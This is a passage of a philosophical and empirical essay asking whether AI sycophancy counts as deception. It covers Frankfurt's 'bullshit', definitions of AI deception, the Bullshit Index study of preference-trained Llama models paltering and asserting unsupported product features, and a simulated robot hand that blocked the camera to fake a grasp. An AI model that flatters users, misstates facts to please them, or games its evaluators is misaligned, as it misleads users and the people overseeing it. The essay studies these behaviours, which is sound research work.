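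White lies show that a person can intend to mislead someone out of a wish to please them. When Teresa's husband told her that the ugly dress looked good, he wanted to spare her feelings, and that worked only if she believed him. So he meant her to believe something false, even though his motive was kind. People who excuse sycophancy because the assistant is only being nice confuse two questions, because a kind motive affects how much we should blame someone but doesn't settle whether they intended to mislead.

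Eylon and Heyd contrast flattery with tact, which avoids the difficulty by leaving things unsaid. A tactful friend might tell the woman that her labels are beautiful and ask who will pay for the advertising. The friend thus spares her some embarrassment without telling her the plan is ready.

### Intending a belief and foreseeing it

The argument depends on whether "relies" is the right word in step 3. We often know that an act will have some effect without doing the act for that effect. Someone who drives to work knows she is wearing down her tyres, but she doesn't drive in order to wear them down. If an assistant's praise gives the user a false belief in the same way, the belief is a side effect, and the assistant has not met the intent condition.

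The philosopher Michael Bratman has the best-known account of the difference between intending an effect and merely expecting it. He imagines two bombers. The first wants to kill children to terrify the enemy into surrender. The second wants to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, but only the first intends them, and Bratman says this intention shapes the first bomber's planning in three ways. He has to work out how to kill the children. He rejects other plans that would get in the way, such as a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. And if the children move, he goes after them. The second bomber does none of this, and would bomb the factory even if the school were empty.

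The marks carry over to the business-plan case if we put the user's belief that the plan is good in place of the deaths.

| Mark of intention | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how to bring it about | The assistant chooses praise that she will find convincing | Her excitement sets off the praise that training made likely |
| Avoiding what would prevent it | It leaves out the cost of finding customers because that might make her doubt | It may leave the cost out, but not for that reason |
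| Trying again when it fails | If she has doubts, it looks for a better argument | If she has doubts, the next reply may simply agree with them |

The last row is relevant to the most familiar kind of sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A model that does this is not acting as if it were determined to make the user believe anything in particular. Suppose she writes back, "Actually, isn't one in ten households far too many?" and the assistant replies that she is absolutely right and the plan is unrealistic. Giving way so quickly is some evidence that the assistant had no settled intention to make her believe its original praise.

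Suppose an assistant praises a user's plan on Monday, then praises her caution on Tuesday when she has doubts. The reversal doesn't prove that the assistant never intended her to believe what it said. Its aim could be to please her, which her belief in the plan did on Monday and her belief in her own caution does better on Tuesday. A human flatterer who changes his story to suit the mood can intend each story to be believed. The assistant's intention depends on whether it gave each reply because she would believe it. If it aims only at a cheerful conversation, and would write the same praise for someone who never believed compliments, it doesn't intend the belief. If it praises her because she will believe it and be pleased, it does, even if it drops the praise a minute later. An assistant can therefore aim to please a user with or without intending her to believe the praise.

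Some philosophers would not draw a line here. Henry Sidgwick proposed, for moral purposes, to count every foreseen consequence of an act as intended. On his usage, a speaker who gives praise knowing that the user will believe it intends her to believe it. This would make Case 2 deception only in versions where the assistant both rates the plan weak and expects the user to believe the praise. The case as described specifies that the assistant rates the plan weak and praises it by habit, but not whether it expects her to believe the praise.

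Sidgwick's proposal has some appeal for assigning blame. Someone who knows that a false remark will cost a stranger her savings can't excuse himself by saying that her belief was a by-product. But we can blame him for recklessness without changing what "intend" means. The distinction between intending a false belief and merely foreseeing it is also useful because whether an assistant intends to mislead predicts whether it will try to keep the user convinced.

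### Speaking without regard for the truth

A sincere adviser and a liar both pay attention to what they believe is true, the adviser in order to report it and the liar in order to steer people away from it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a speaker who does neither, because he doesn't care what is true. One example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about America's founders and their divine guidance. He wants his audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country. He isn't trying to give them false beliefs about American history, and whether the history is right makes no difference to his speech.

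Bullshit, in this sense, can be true. Frankfurt also allows that the bullshitter may neither deceive nor intend to deceive anyone about the facts or his own beliefs. He adds, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The orator passes for someone telling us about history. Eylon and Heyd find the same kind of false belief, about what the speaker is trying to do, in flattery that uses a true compliment.

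Frankfurt's bullshitter still has an intention, since he tries to hide what he is doing. In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT and extended it to speakers with no such intention. As *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* summarises their view, "soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intent to deceive people about the speaker's commitment to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but more tentative about whether it produces the hard kind.

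"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, which is speech made without concern for the truth and without intent to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, whether or not it has intentions. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they must reflect what its developers built it to do, which is to continue a text convincingly. True sentences often make convincing continuations, so the output can be right more often than chance would allow, but human bullshitters also get plenty of things right without aiming at the truth.

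An obvious reply to the first half of the dilemma is that a stone doesn't intend to convey truths either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that a stone doesn't produce text that looks like claims. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to using Frankfurt's category here, which it describes as partly moral. The objection has some force. We look down on the orator because he could have cared about the history and didn't bother. If ChatGPT could never have cared about anything, it is "indifferent" only in the way a dice roll is. "Soft bullshit" can still describe how the text is produced, but the contempt Frankfurt attached to the word has no obvious target.

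Training a model to predict text doesn't settle how the finished model handles the truth. A model will predict the next line of a geography book better if it internally represents which cities are capitals, and raters in preference training sometimes reward a correct answer because it is correct. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given reply depends on the model's own representation of the facts.

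Hicks, Humphries and Slater's conclusion is also too broad to help much with sycophancy. It covers everything ChatGPT writes, so the correct reply that 18 − 12 is 6 is bullshit just as much as the flattering reply that it is 5. They accept that the label applies even when the model is right. But explaining what is wrong with the flattering reply in particular requires a notion of indifference to truth that comes in degrees and can vary between replies or stages of training.

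### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference as a matter of degree. They compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For the belief they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gives to the first piece of its answer. For the claim they record whether the model, when talking to the user, presents the statement as true or false. If its claims rise and fall with its beliefs, it is paying attention to the truth. The Bullshit Index (BI) measures how far the two come apart:

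BI = 1 − |r|

r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is a correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims, m₁ is its average belief in the statements it claims are true, and m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is s, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. An index near 0 means the claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on beliefs.

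In a hypothetical example, four users submit business plans A, B, C and D to an assistant, which believes each is good with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The users who submitted A and D are excited, and the other two are calm.

| Plan | Belief that it is good | Honest assistant | Follows excitement | Reverses its beliefs | Praises everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Good | Good | Not good | Good |
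| B | 0.8 | Good | Not good | Not good | Good |
| C | 0.3 | Not good | Not good | Good | Good |
| D | 0.2 | Not good | Good | Good | Good |
| BI | | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | Undefined |

For the honest assistant, m₁ is 0.85 and m₀ is 0.25, a difference of 0.6. The spread is about 0.304, and half the claims are "good", so r = (0.6 / 0.304) × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is about 0.01. For the assistant that follows excitement, the average belief is 0.55 both for the plans it calls good and for those it doesn't. The difference and r are therefore both 0, and the index is 1.

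The assistant that states the opposite of its beliefs gets the same index as the honest one. Liang and colleagues intend this, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. They distinguish the two by the sign of r, which is positive for honesty and negative for systematic lying.

The last column is more awkward because the formula uses m₀, and an assistant that calls every plan good doesn't have one. The formula therefore can't give an index for the most thorough flatterer.

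### What preference training changed

Liang and colleagues applied the index to small versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, the assistant could look up a product's features while the customer saw only its price. The customer asked about a particular feature, and the researchers varied the information the assistant had about it. They concentrated on the cheapest product because the customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature, which gave the assistant the strongest incentive to say it did. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

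| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), a large change. Liang and colleagues found that the model's measured beliefs had not become less accurate to match its claims, and that after training it asserted features much more often even when its measured belief in them was low. They conclude that the training left the model's knowledge of the facts mostly intact but made it less likely to report them accurately.

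This is some of the best evidence that preference training doesn't always work by confusing the model, as it does in Case 3. It is also evidence against the broadest version of the claim about ChatGPT, that every reply from a language model is equally indifferent to the truth, because training made the replies more indifferent.

The table suggests that the assistant was not completely indifferent to the truth after training. It still claimed a feature most often when the product had it, less often when it had no information, and least often when it knew the product lacked it. But a strong pull toward the welcome answer hid most of the effect of what it knew.

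Liang and colleagues call false or unsupported positive claims "deception", and one of their hypotheses is that training for satisfaction drives it. They use "effective intent" to mean the outcomes a model prioritises. They have not shown deception in the strict sense, because they didn't test whether the assistant made its claims in order to get customers to believe them. The results in the last row of the table could come from a plan to convince customers or from a habit of making positive claims.

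They also looked for four forms of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering of the kind Mary used on John. In the shop, training raised the frequency of paltering by 57.8% and of unverified claims by 55.6%, while the share of replies with a top satisfaction rating rose above 80%. The estimated harm to customers from paltering, on the study's scale of how well their purchase served them, also rose from 0.49 to 0.89. In 2,400 scenarios with 100 other assistant roles, the four forms increased by only about 8% to 10%, so the shop results probably overstate the effect in other settings.

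A language model did the labelling, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but individual raters hardly agreed with one another about what counted (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18). The study lists sycophancy, meaning insincere flattery and agreement, as a kind of bullshit, but the researchers counted only four other forms, so the results on product features are only indirect evidence about flattery. The models were also small, and their training focused more narrowly on satisfaction than a commercial developer's would, so the size of the rise is not a reliable guide to current assistants.

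### What the index cannot show

The index is based on a correlation across a set of claims, so it can't be calculated for a single reply, such as the compliment the woman received on her coffee plan. If her assistant had a high index, it would still be more likely that the assistant gave the compliment regardless of how it rated the plan, just as a doctor's poor record makes a particular diagnosis more doubtful.

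Intermediate values of the index are also hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant in the example calls plans A, B and C good and admits that D is not. Its index is 0.34. It may have deliberately lied to the owner of plan C because that user was about to pay for a subscription, or the user's exclamation marks may have triggered a compliment. The index is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure why the assistant's claim differed from its belief. It therefore can't distinguish partial indifference to the truth from selective lying, which is how most human liars behave.

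The calculation also assumes that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question reveals what it believes. Liang and colleagues follow an established practice here, but the question and the conversation are different prompts, and the model may compute something different in each. If so, a gap between its answer and what it says in the conversation could mean that it ignored its belief, or that its belief changed with the prompt.

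### Which of the four cases are bullshit

Case 4 is the closest fit for soft bullshit. The assistant has no view of the plan, so it would have praised the plan whatever its quality, and the user takes the praise for an assessment. Frankfurt's own version would also require the assistant to hide what it is doing, but an assistant whose praise is only the usual continuation of the user's message isn't deliberately hiding anything.

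Case 2 is also bullshit, although less obviously, because the assistant does have a rating. The rating has no influence on the reply, since the assistant would have praised a strong plan from an equally excited user in the same words. A bullshitter can know the truth. The orator may know a good deal of history, but he is still bullshitting because he doesn't consult it.

In Case 1 the assistant lies. It may also be bullshitting, if it would have written the same praise without checking the plan. Frankfurt allowed for this combination in a later reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. He thought that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring whether it is true, and that they are also lying when they happen to know it is false. So a reply can be both bullshit and deceptive in the strict sense.

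Case 3 is the hardest to classify. The praise matches the assistant's rating of the plan, so by Frankfurt's standard the assistant is reporting what it takes to be true, and a set of such replies would have a low index. But the rating followed the user's enthusiasm, much as the groveller in Eylon and Heyd's account talks himself into admiration. Whether the index would detect this depends on the context in which someone asks the multiple-choice question. The assistant would rate the plan highly if asked mid-conversation, and its praise would look honest. If the prompt gave no sign of what the user hopes to hear, the assistant might rate the same plan as weak, and the praise would look like bullshit.

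## Applying definitions that do not require intention

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and *Photinus* females who are ready to mate flash back from the ground. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes give the same answer and eat the males that fly down to them. It seems right to say that a *Photuris* female deceives the male, even though she has no plan for what he will believe and flashes because it brings her food.

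Some plants grow colourful parts that make them look thornier than they are, though plants have no intentions. Examples like this lead some philosophers to define deception without requiring intent. If a plant can deceive without intending to, perhaps an assistant that praises a weak business plan out of trained habit can too.

The intent condition helps keep honest mistakes from counting as deception, so a definition without it needs another way to exclude them. For example, low-ranking male monkeys sometimes give the leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join their group. The others flee up the trees, and the stranger stays out. A monkey that gives the alarm because he has mistaken a bush for a leopard misleads the others just as much, but he has only made a mistake. Under a common definition of animal deception, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation, misleads the receiver,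 and systematically benefits the sender. This definition includes alarms that keep rivals out but excludes mistakes about bushes, because they bring the sender no such benefit.

### Deception as a matter of function

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, also drops the requirement that anyone benefit. On his functional view, something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. Nobody has to intend to mislead, but deception is never an accident or a mistake.

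The function of a trait or behaviour, in this sense, is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread or lasted. If striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred biting flies, then deterring flies is the function of the stripes. When one effect leads to another, the function is the first one. The heart's function is to beat, and blood circulation is a beneficial result. Similarly, when a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function is to mislead predators, and the beneficial result is that they leave it alone.

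The view also covers people who know what effect their action has but not how it works. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils because they and their admirers thought large pupils beautiful. Modern research suggests that large pupils attract people because they are a sign of sexual arousal. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression that the woman was aroused, though she only wanted to look attractive. Krstić calls this "deceptive" but not "deceitful", a word he reserves for people who intend to mislead.

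One could object to calling these women deceivers. Krstić replies that other definitions of animal deception, such as the one based on benefit, also classify them as deceivers. That will persuade only someone who already thinks that a definition made for fireflies should apply to people. The case for applying such a definition to AI assistants is stronger, because training shaped their behaviour much as natural selection shaped the firefly's, and because their intentions are in dispute anyway.

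### Whether sycophantic replies have the function of misleading

Preference training is a kind of selection because it makes high-scoring replies more likely, and a habit of praise can acquire a function from it. Identifying that function requires working out how praise for weak work led to high scores.

Suppose a rater submits a poor poem she wrote and sees two replies. One calls the poem moving, and the other points out that half the lines don't scan. She believes the praise, is pleased by it, and marks that reply as the better one. Her false belief produced her approval. On Krstić's view, the function of the praise is to mislead, and approval is the beneficial result, like the firefly's meal. A habit that exists only to win approval is therefore still deceptive if it works by misleading people.

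Now suppose the rater is comparing replies to a stranger's poem. She can see that the poem is poor, but she prefers the praise because it is kind. The praise got a high score without misleading her. If most of the training went like this, the function of the praise is to please, and any false belief a later user forms is a by-product.

In real training, people probably reward praise partly because it misleads them and partly for other reasons. Researchers could estimate the balance by showing the same weak work, with the same praising and critical replies, to people who know the work's faults and people who don't. If only those who don't know the faults prefer the praise, they prefer it because it misleads them. If both groups prefer it equally, misleading contributes little.

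*AI Deception*, the 2023 survey by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, gives a clearer example. Researchers at OpenAI used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The reviewers watched from one camera angle, and the system learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Reviewers would hardly have approved if they had known that the hand had never touched the ball. The system therefore won approval only by misleading them, although it had no explicit awareness of them.

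Agreement with a factual error is harder to fit into this account. A rater who thinks that 18 − 12 is 5 approves of a reply that gives 5 because it matches her belief. The reply may make her more confident in her mistake, but it scored well because she already held that mistaken belief. Misleading her therefore looks more like a by-product than it does in the case of the poet who believes the praise she receives. A functional definition may cover only some forms of sycophancy.

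The verdict also depends on the rule that a function is the nearest effect, which philosophers of biology dispute. If a function can be a more distant effect, the function of the praise could be to win approval, and misleading could be only a means to that. The definition would then no longer clearly cover even the praise for the poem.

### Definitions made for AI

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and this pattern makes sense as a way of promoting some other outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing users. The system needn't literally have beliefs or goals.

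"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" lists sycophancy as a kind of deception, alongside strategic deception, imitation and unfaithful explanations of a model's own reasoning. Its main example comes from a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, who gave models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question. The biography didn't mention the user's view on that question, but the models tended to give the opinion one would expect such a person to hold, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat. The answers follow a pattern, but it is less clear what false belief the user forms, since people disagree about whether gun control is right. The false belief is most likely about the assistant, if the user assumes it would give a Republican the same opinion.

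Park and colleagues concede that a sycophantic system may not "know" it is producing false beliefs, and that some people will therefore deny that it deceives. They reply that the false beliefs in their examples are not accidental, because they are systematically related to something in the system's training or functioning. Similarly, a grocer might trust his scales and never check them because business is good. If they always read heavy, rather than sometimes heavy and sometimes light, his customers have more than bad luck to complain about.

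But the definition also covers models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model's goal is to imitate text rather than to report the truth. A model could therefore count as deceptive even if it had learned the misconception from its training text and nothing inside it represented the claim as false.

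Other definitions for AI borrow more directly from the study of animals. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes one by Kenton and colleagues, which applies when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, the response benefits the sender, and X is false. A 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, likewise starts from animal signalling and requires an outcome that benefits the system. It is hard to say what benefits an assistant. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at its training objective, or at the objectives inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow a guide, and thinks inferring objectives from behaviour is about as hard as finding out what the system prefers.

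### What the user would believe after looking into it

Under Tarsney's own definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In those conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given the question's difficulty, but she needn't reason well or draw the right conclusions. The definition doesn't mention the speaker's benefits, beliefs or aims.

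Suppose the woman with the coffee plan gives it a 60% chance of success, but would give it 20% if she read everything public about subscription businesses and thought it over for a month. Praise that raises her estimate to 85% is then deceptive. Praise can also be deceptive when it moves her estimate in the right direction but too far. If she had started at 30% and would have settled on 40%, a reply that took her to 70% would leave her further from her considered view.

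Tarsney compares the woman's beliefs with what she would endorse, not with the truth, to avoid paternalism. An AI system that hid evidence about the side effects of vaccines might lead some irrational people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. If deception meant leading people away from the belief the evidence supports, this system would not have deceived them about vaccine safety. Tarsney doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which beliefs an AI system may promote in such ways. The disadvantage is that whether the system deceives a user depends on the user's own judgement. If the woman would still think her plan excellent after a month of reading, the praise doesn't deceive her about the plan, however weak the plan is.

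Any definition based on effects risks counting everything as deceptive, because almost any statement leaves someone with a false belief about something. A teacher who says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets gives her pupils a wrong picture of electrons while helping them to understand atoms. Tarsney's definition partly avoids this problem because it always concerns a particular question and depends on what the hearer would endorse as appropriate for her actual circumstances. A pupil who later studied quantum mechanics might well agree that the simple picture was appropriate for a beginner.

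This standard is stricter than the one people apply to each other. A lawyer may tell the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent when she isn't. A car maker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney argues that people can live with such mild deception because they expect it and can allow for it, and because nobody is far better at persuasion than everyone else.

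Tarsney thinks neither condition is safe to assume with AI. People haven't had long enough with these systems to learn to discount what they read. A system can write personalised messages to millions of people at once, and may learn to mislead very effectively without saying anything false. People may also come to trust assistants as blindly as Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps.

These are good reasons to hold the assistant to a higher standard than a friend who calls the coffee plan excellent. The woman knows that her friend is fond of her, and he isn't advising thousands of other people who are about to resign. But reasons for adopting a rule don't show that "deception" already has this meaning. Tarsney claims only that such an AI statement should be *treated* as deceptive.

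### A minimum test with degrees above it

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) defines a capacity for deception, so its test classifies systems rather than single replies. At a minimum, a system has this capacity if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, in progress) gives the exact conditions. The system must be able to behave in a way that causes false beliefs or prevents people from acquiring true ones, and this behaviour must occur because the false beliefs serve its goals.

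Here, a system has a "goal" if saying so helps explain or predict its behaviour. The goal need not directly control what the system does or combine flexibly with anything like beliefs. For example, it may be useful to say that an assistant has the goal of getting good ratings, even if nothing inside it represents ratings.

The word "because" raises the same problem as the function of praise. An assistant meets the test for deception if its praise earns good ratings by giving people false beliefs. If people would rate the praise just as highly without believing it, the false beliefs don't explain the assistant's behaviour, and sycophancy alone isn't evidence that it can deceive.

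Dung then places each system that passes the test on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Explicitness is whether the system has explicit internal representations, and situational awareness is how much information it has about its circumstances. The assistants in Cases 1 and 2 might both pass, but the dimensions could still distinguish them. The one in Case 1 would presumably be more explicit, since it praises the plan in order to affect what the user thinks.

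### Measuring the listener's shift in belief

If deception is a matter of what happens to the listener, researchers should be able to measure it there. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, list the relevant facts as yes-or-no statements, such as whether a house has a garage. They then estimate how probable the listener thinks each statement is before and after the conversation. Their measure, called belief misalignment, is

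M = (E₁ − E₀) / n

where E₀ is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts at the start, E₁ is the distance at the end, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent.

Two false statements about the coffee plan are that signing up one in ten households is realistic and that the plan covers the cost of finding customers. If the user gives these statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 at first, and 0.9 and 0.8 after one reply full of praise, her total error rises from 1.1 to 1.7, so M is 0.6. If a frank reply had instead lowered the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, M would have been −0.8. A true but misleading remark can also increase M. Telling her that she'd have "a very healthy business" with one in ten households signed up does so if it makes her more confident that the figure is realistic.

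In the experiments, language models played both speaker and listener. The speaker was a seller who wanted a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist promoting a healthy lifestyle, a charity worker seeking a donation, or a negotiator bargaining over a set of items. The speaker's private instructions contained the true facts. The listener's instructions gave it no reason to suspect deception. A language model also estimated what the listener believed.

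To see whether the measure matches what people regard as deceptive, 20 annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive).

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Total change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages that a judge model called deceptive | 0.672 |
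| Share of messages that a judge model called false | 0.609 |
| Judge model's rating of how deceptive each message was | 0.584 |

The gap between the top two measures means little with so few dialogues. But both measures of the listener's beliefs did better than the three based on individual messages, which somewhat supports the idea that people judge deception partly by its effect.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight older models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Without instructions to deceive, the models had an average belief misalignment of 0.41 on a measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The study's headline figure, that models deceived in about 26% of their turns, matches the average share of messages that the judge model called deceptive, so it doesn't come from the shifts in belief.

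For two sizes of Llama, the researchers could compare a base model with a version that had gone through instruction tuning, which includes preference training. Higher scores mean the listener ended up further from the facts.

| Speaker's task | Smaller model, base | Smaller model, tuned | Larger model, base | Larger model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
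| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The tuned models misled house buyers more and people seeking nutrition advice less. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuning often makes models more deceptive in strategic tasks, where deception helps them succeed. The Llama scores support this for selling but not for bargaining, where the smaller model's score fell and the larger model's stayed the same.

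The researchers also used the measure as a penalty when they trained a small Llama model to sell houses. The resulting model scored 0.11 on the measure, 77.6% lower than the ordinary tuned version's 0.49. It was also less successful at the task, averaging 0.40 compared with 0.53. A measure that ignores intention can therefore still help developers make a model less misleading.

These speakers were trying to persuade someone, so the results don't show how often assistants mislead people by flattering them. The measure also doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies. This weakness is harder to see here because each speaker had the true facts in its instructions, so honest mistakes were less likely. An assistant judging a business plan has no such list of facts. If it gives the user a sincere overestimate of demand for coffee, the user's error grows just as much as if it had lied.

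### Mary's phone and the seahorse emoji

Thormann's main objection to definitions like Tarsney's and Dung's concerns honest error. In his example, it is Monday, but Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. When she tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, he laughs at her for not knowing what day it is. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

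Mary's statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, because it moved John away from the belief he would have held if he had seen the correct date. She also seems to meet Dung's conditions, since John's false belief stops him mocking her, and that is why she showed him the phone. But it would be unfair to accuse her of deceiving him, because she believed the statement herself.

Thormann gives a similar example with a language model. Suppose Unicode, the standard that defines computer characters, contains no seahorse emoji, but people on several internet forums claim it does. A model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user who already believes the emoji exists asks about it, the model says it exists. She asks for a source, and it gives her a link to one of the forums, which convinces her.

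The answer is deceptive on Tarsney's definition. It also meets Dung's conditions if the model has the goal of satisfying users and backing up its answers helps it do so. Thormann allows that one might call this deception in some minimal sense, but denies that it is strategic deception, because the model answered in line with what it represented as true.

Dung can reply that his test is only a minimum. Thormann himself reports that when Dung judges whether a system deceives, he gives any beliefs it has more weight than whether the false belief serves its goals. This answers the case of Mary, who has beliefs. It helps less with the seahorse model, because the dispute over whether language models have beliefs is a large part of why a less demanding test is appealing. Thormann instead defines strategic deception using states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do, but require less than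 human beliefs and desires.

Tarsney can accept the verdict, because he aims to protect listeners, and John wastes his walk to the seminar room whether or not Mary lied. He says that a system able to persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". This position is consistent, but it gives up a distinction that matters for fixing these systems. If the seahorse model is given an official list of emojis, its answer should change. But an assistant that praises a plan by habit already rates the plan as weak, so more information about coffee subscriptions may not stop the praise.

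One could try to save Dung's conditions by reading them as requiring the behaviour to depend on the belief being *false*. This would exclude Mary, who would have shown John the phone just as readily if it really had been Tuesday. But it would also exclude an assistant that praises every plan, because it would have praised a good one too. The relevant difference is that Mary would have kept the phone in her pocket if she had thought it was Monday, whereas the assistant in Case 2 praises the plan despite rating it as weak. Any definition that uses this difference brings back something very like the belief condition.

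*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines a deceptive algorithm without mentioning mental states, as one that causes someone to accept a false claim as true but does not itself operate as though the claim is true. Accepting a claim means acting as though it is true, so the user accepts that her plan is good when she resigns. The seahorse model presumably operates as though the emoji exists, for instance by offering to use it in a message, so it isn't deceptive. But if the assistant calls the coffee plan excellent and then, when the user asks for a sales forecast, assumes that one household in a hundred will sign up, it is not operating as though her plan is good, so it has deceived her. The test is harder to apply if the forecast repeats her figure of one in ten, since the assistant may be using that figure only because she supplied it.

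Krstić's definition also excludes both examples. Mary sincerely told John the wrong date her phone had given her, and the function of sincerely reporting a belief is not to mislead. Likewise, nothing suggests that training favoured the claim about the seahorse because it misled anyone.

### Verdicts on the four cases

The verdicts below assume that the praise makes the user more confident in her weak plan, and that she would think less of the plan if she studied the available information.

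| Definition | Case 1: rates it weak, praises it to convince her | Case 2: rates it weak, praises by habit | Case 3: her enthusiasm changed its rating | Case 4: no rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krstić | Deceptive, and also deceitful | Deceptive if training favoured the habit because it misled people | Not deceptive, unless the change in the rating has that function | Same as Case 2 |
| Park and colleagues | Deceptive if part of a pattern | Deceptive if part of a pattern | Deceptive if part of a pattern | Deceptive if part of a pattern |
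| Tarsney | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Dung (capacity to deceive) | Passes | Passes if the false beliefs explain the habit | May pass the minimum test, but its sincere belief counts against deception | Passes if the false beliefs explain the praise |
| *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

Belief misalignment isn't in the table because it is a score that doesn't classify a case as deceptive or not. The score would be the same in all four cases, since the user reads the same words and her beliefs change by the same amount.

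Case 2 is an example of what Smith and colleagues call conditioned deception, misleading behaviour that is a trained or evolved response, without any aim to influence what the hearer believes. Their standard example is an opossum that plays dead out of fear. Thormann suggests that sycophancy may work like this if a model agrees with users simply because contradicting them led to bad ratings. Smith and colleagues set such behaviour aside when they discuss strategic deception, but most definitions in the table can cover it.

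On the functional view, the assistant in Case 4 could be deceptive even though it has no rating of the plan. Whether it is depends on where the praise came from. If the model praises excited people only because the people whose writing it learned from did so, training favored the praise because it predicted the next words, and the praise doesn't have the function of misleading. If preference training later strengthened the praise because raters believed it, the same words can have acquired that function.

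Case 3 divides the definitions most sharply. The assistant's mistakes lean toward what the user hopes to hear, whereas the seahorse model would make its mistake whoever was asking. Like the groveller who talks himself into admiration, the assistant is sincere but unreliable. Krstić's account also covers self-deception, and allows that a process which misleads the speaker can have the function of misleading. If raters preferred praise with convincing reasons, and a model wrote better reasons when its own rating had shifted toward the user's, training could have favoured the shift because of the false beliefs it produced. The assistant would then be deceptive in Krstić's sense even though it reported its rating accurately.

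## Checking whether the model holds a different view from the one it states

The assistant writes the same compliment in Cases 2 and 3, but it rates the plan as weak in Case 2 and good in Case 3. To tell the cases apart, researchers need evidence of how the model rates the plan beyond the compliment itself.

Economists often use money to check whether people believe what they say. Someone who can win a dollar by betting on whether the coffee business survives has a reason to pick the outcome she thinks is more likely, whatever she has told the founder. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can restart a model from the same state as often as they like, so that it has no memory of the last question, and can read and change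 every number it computes.

### Four standards for calling something a belief

Researchers may find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that seems to mark sentences as true or false. They usually read it with a probe, a small separate program that receives those numbers but not the text. This is like working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating such a pattern as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

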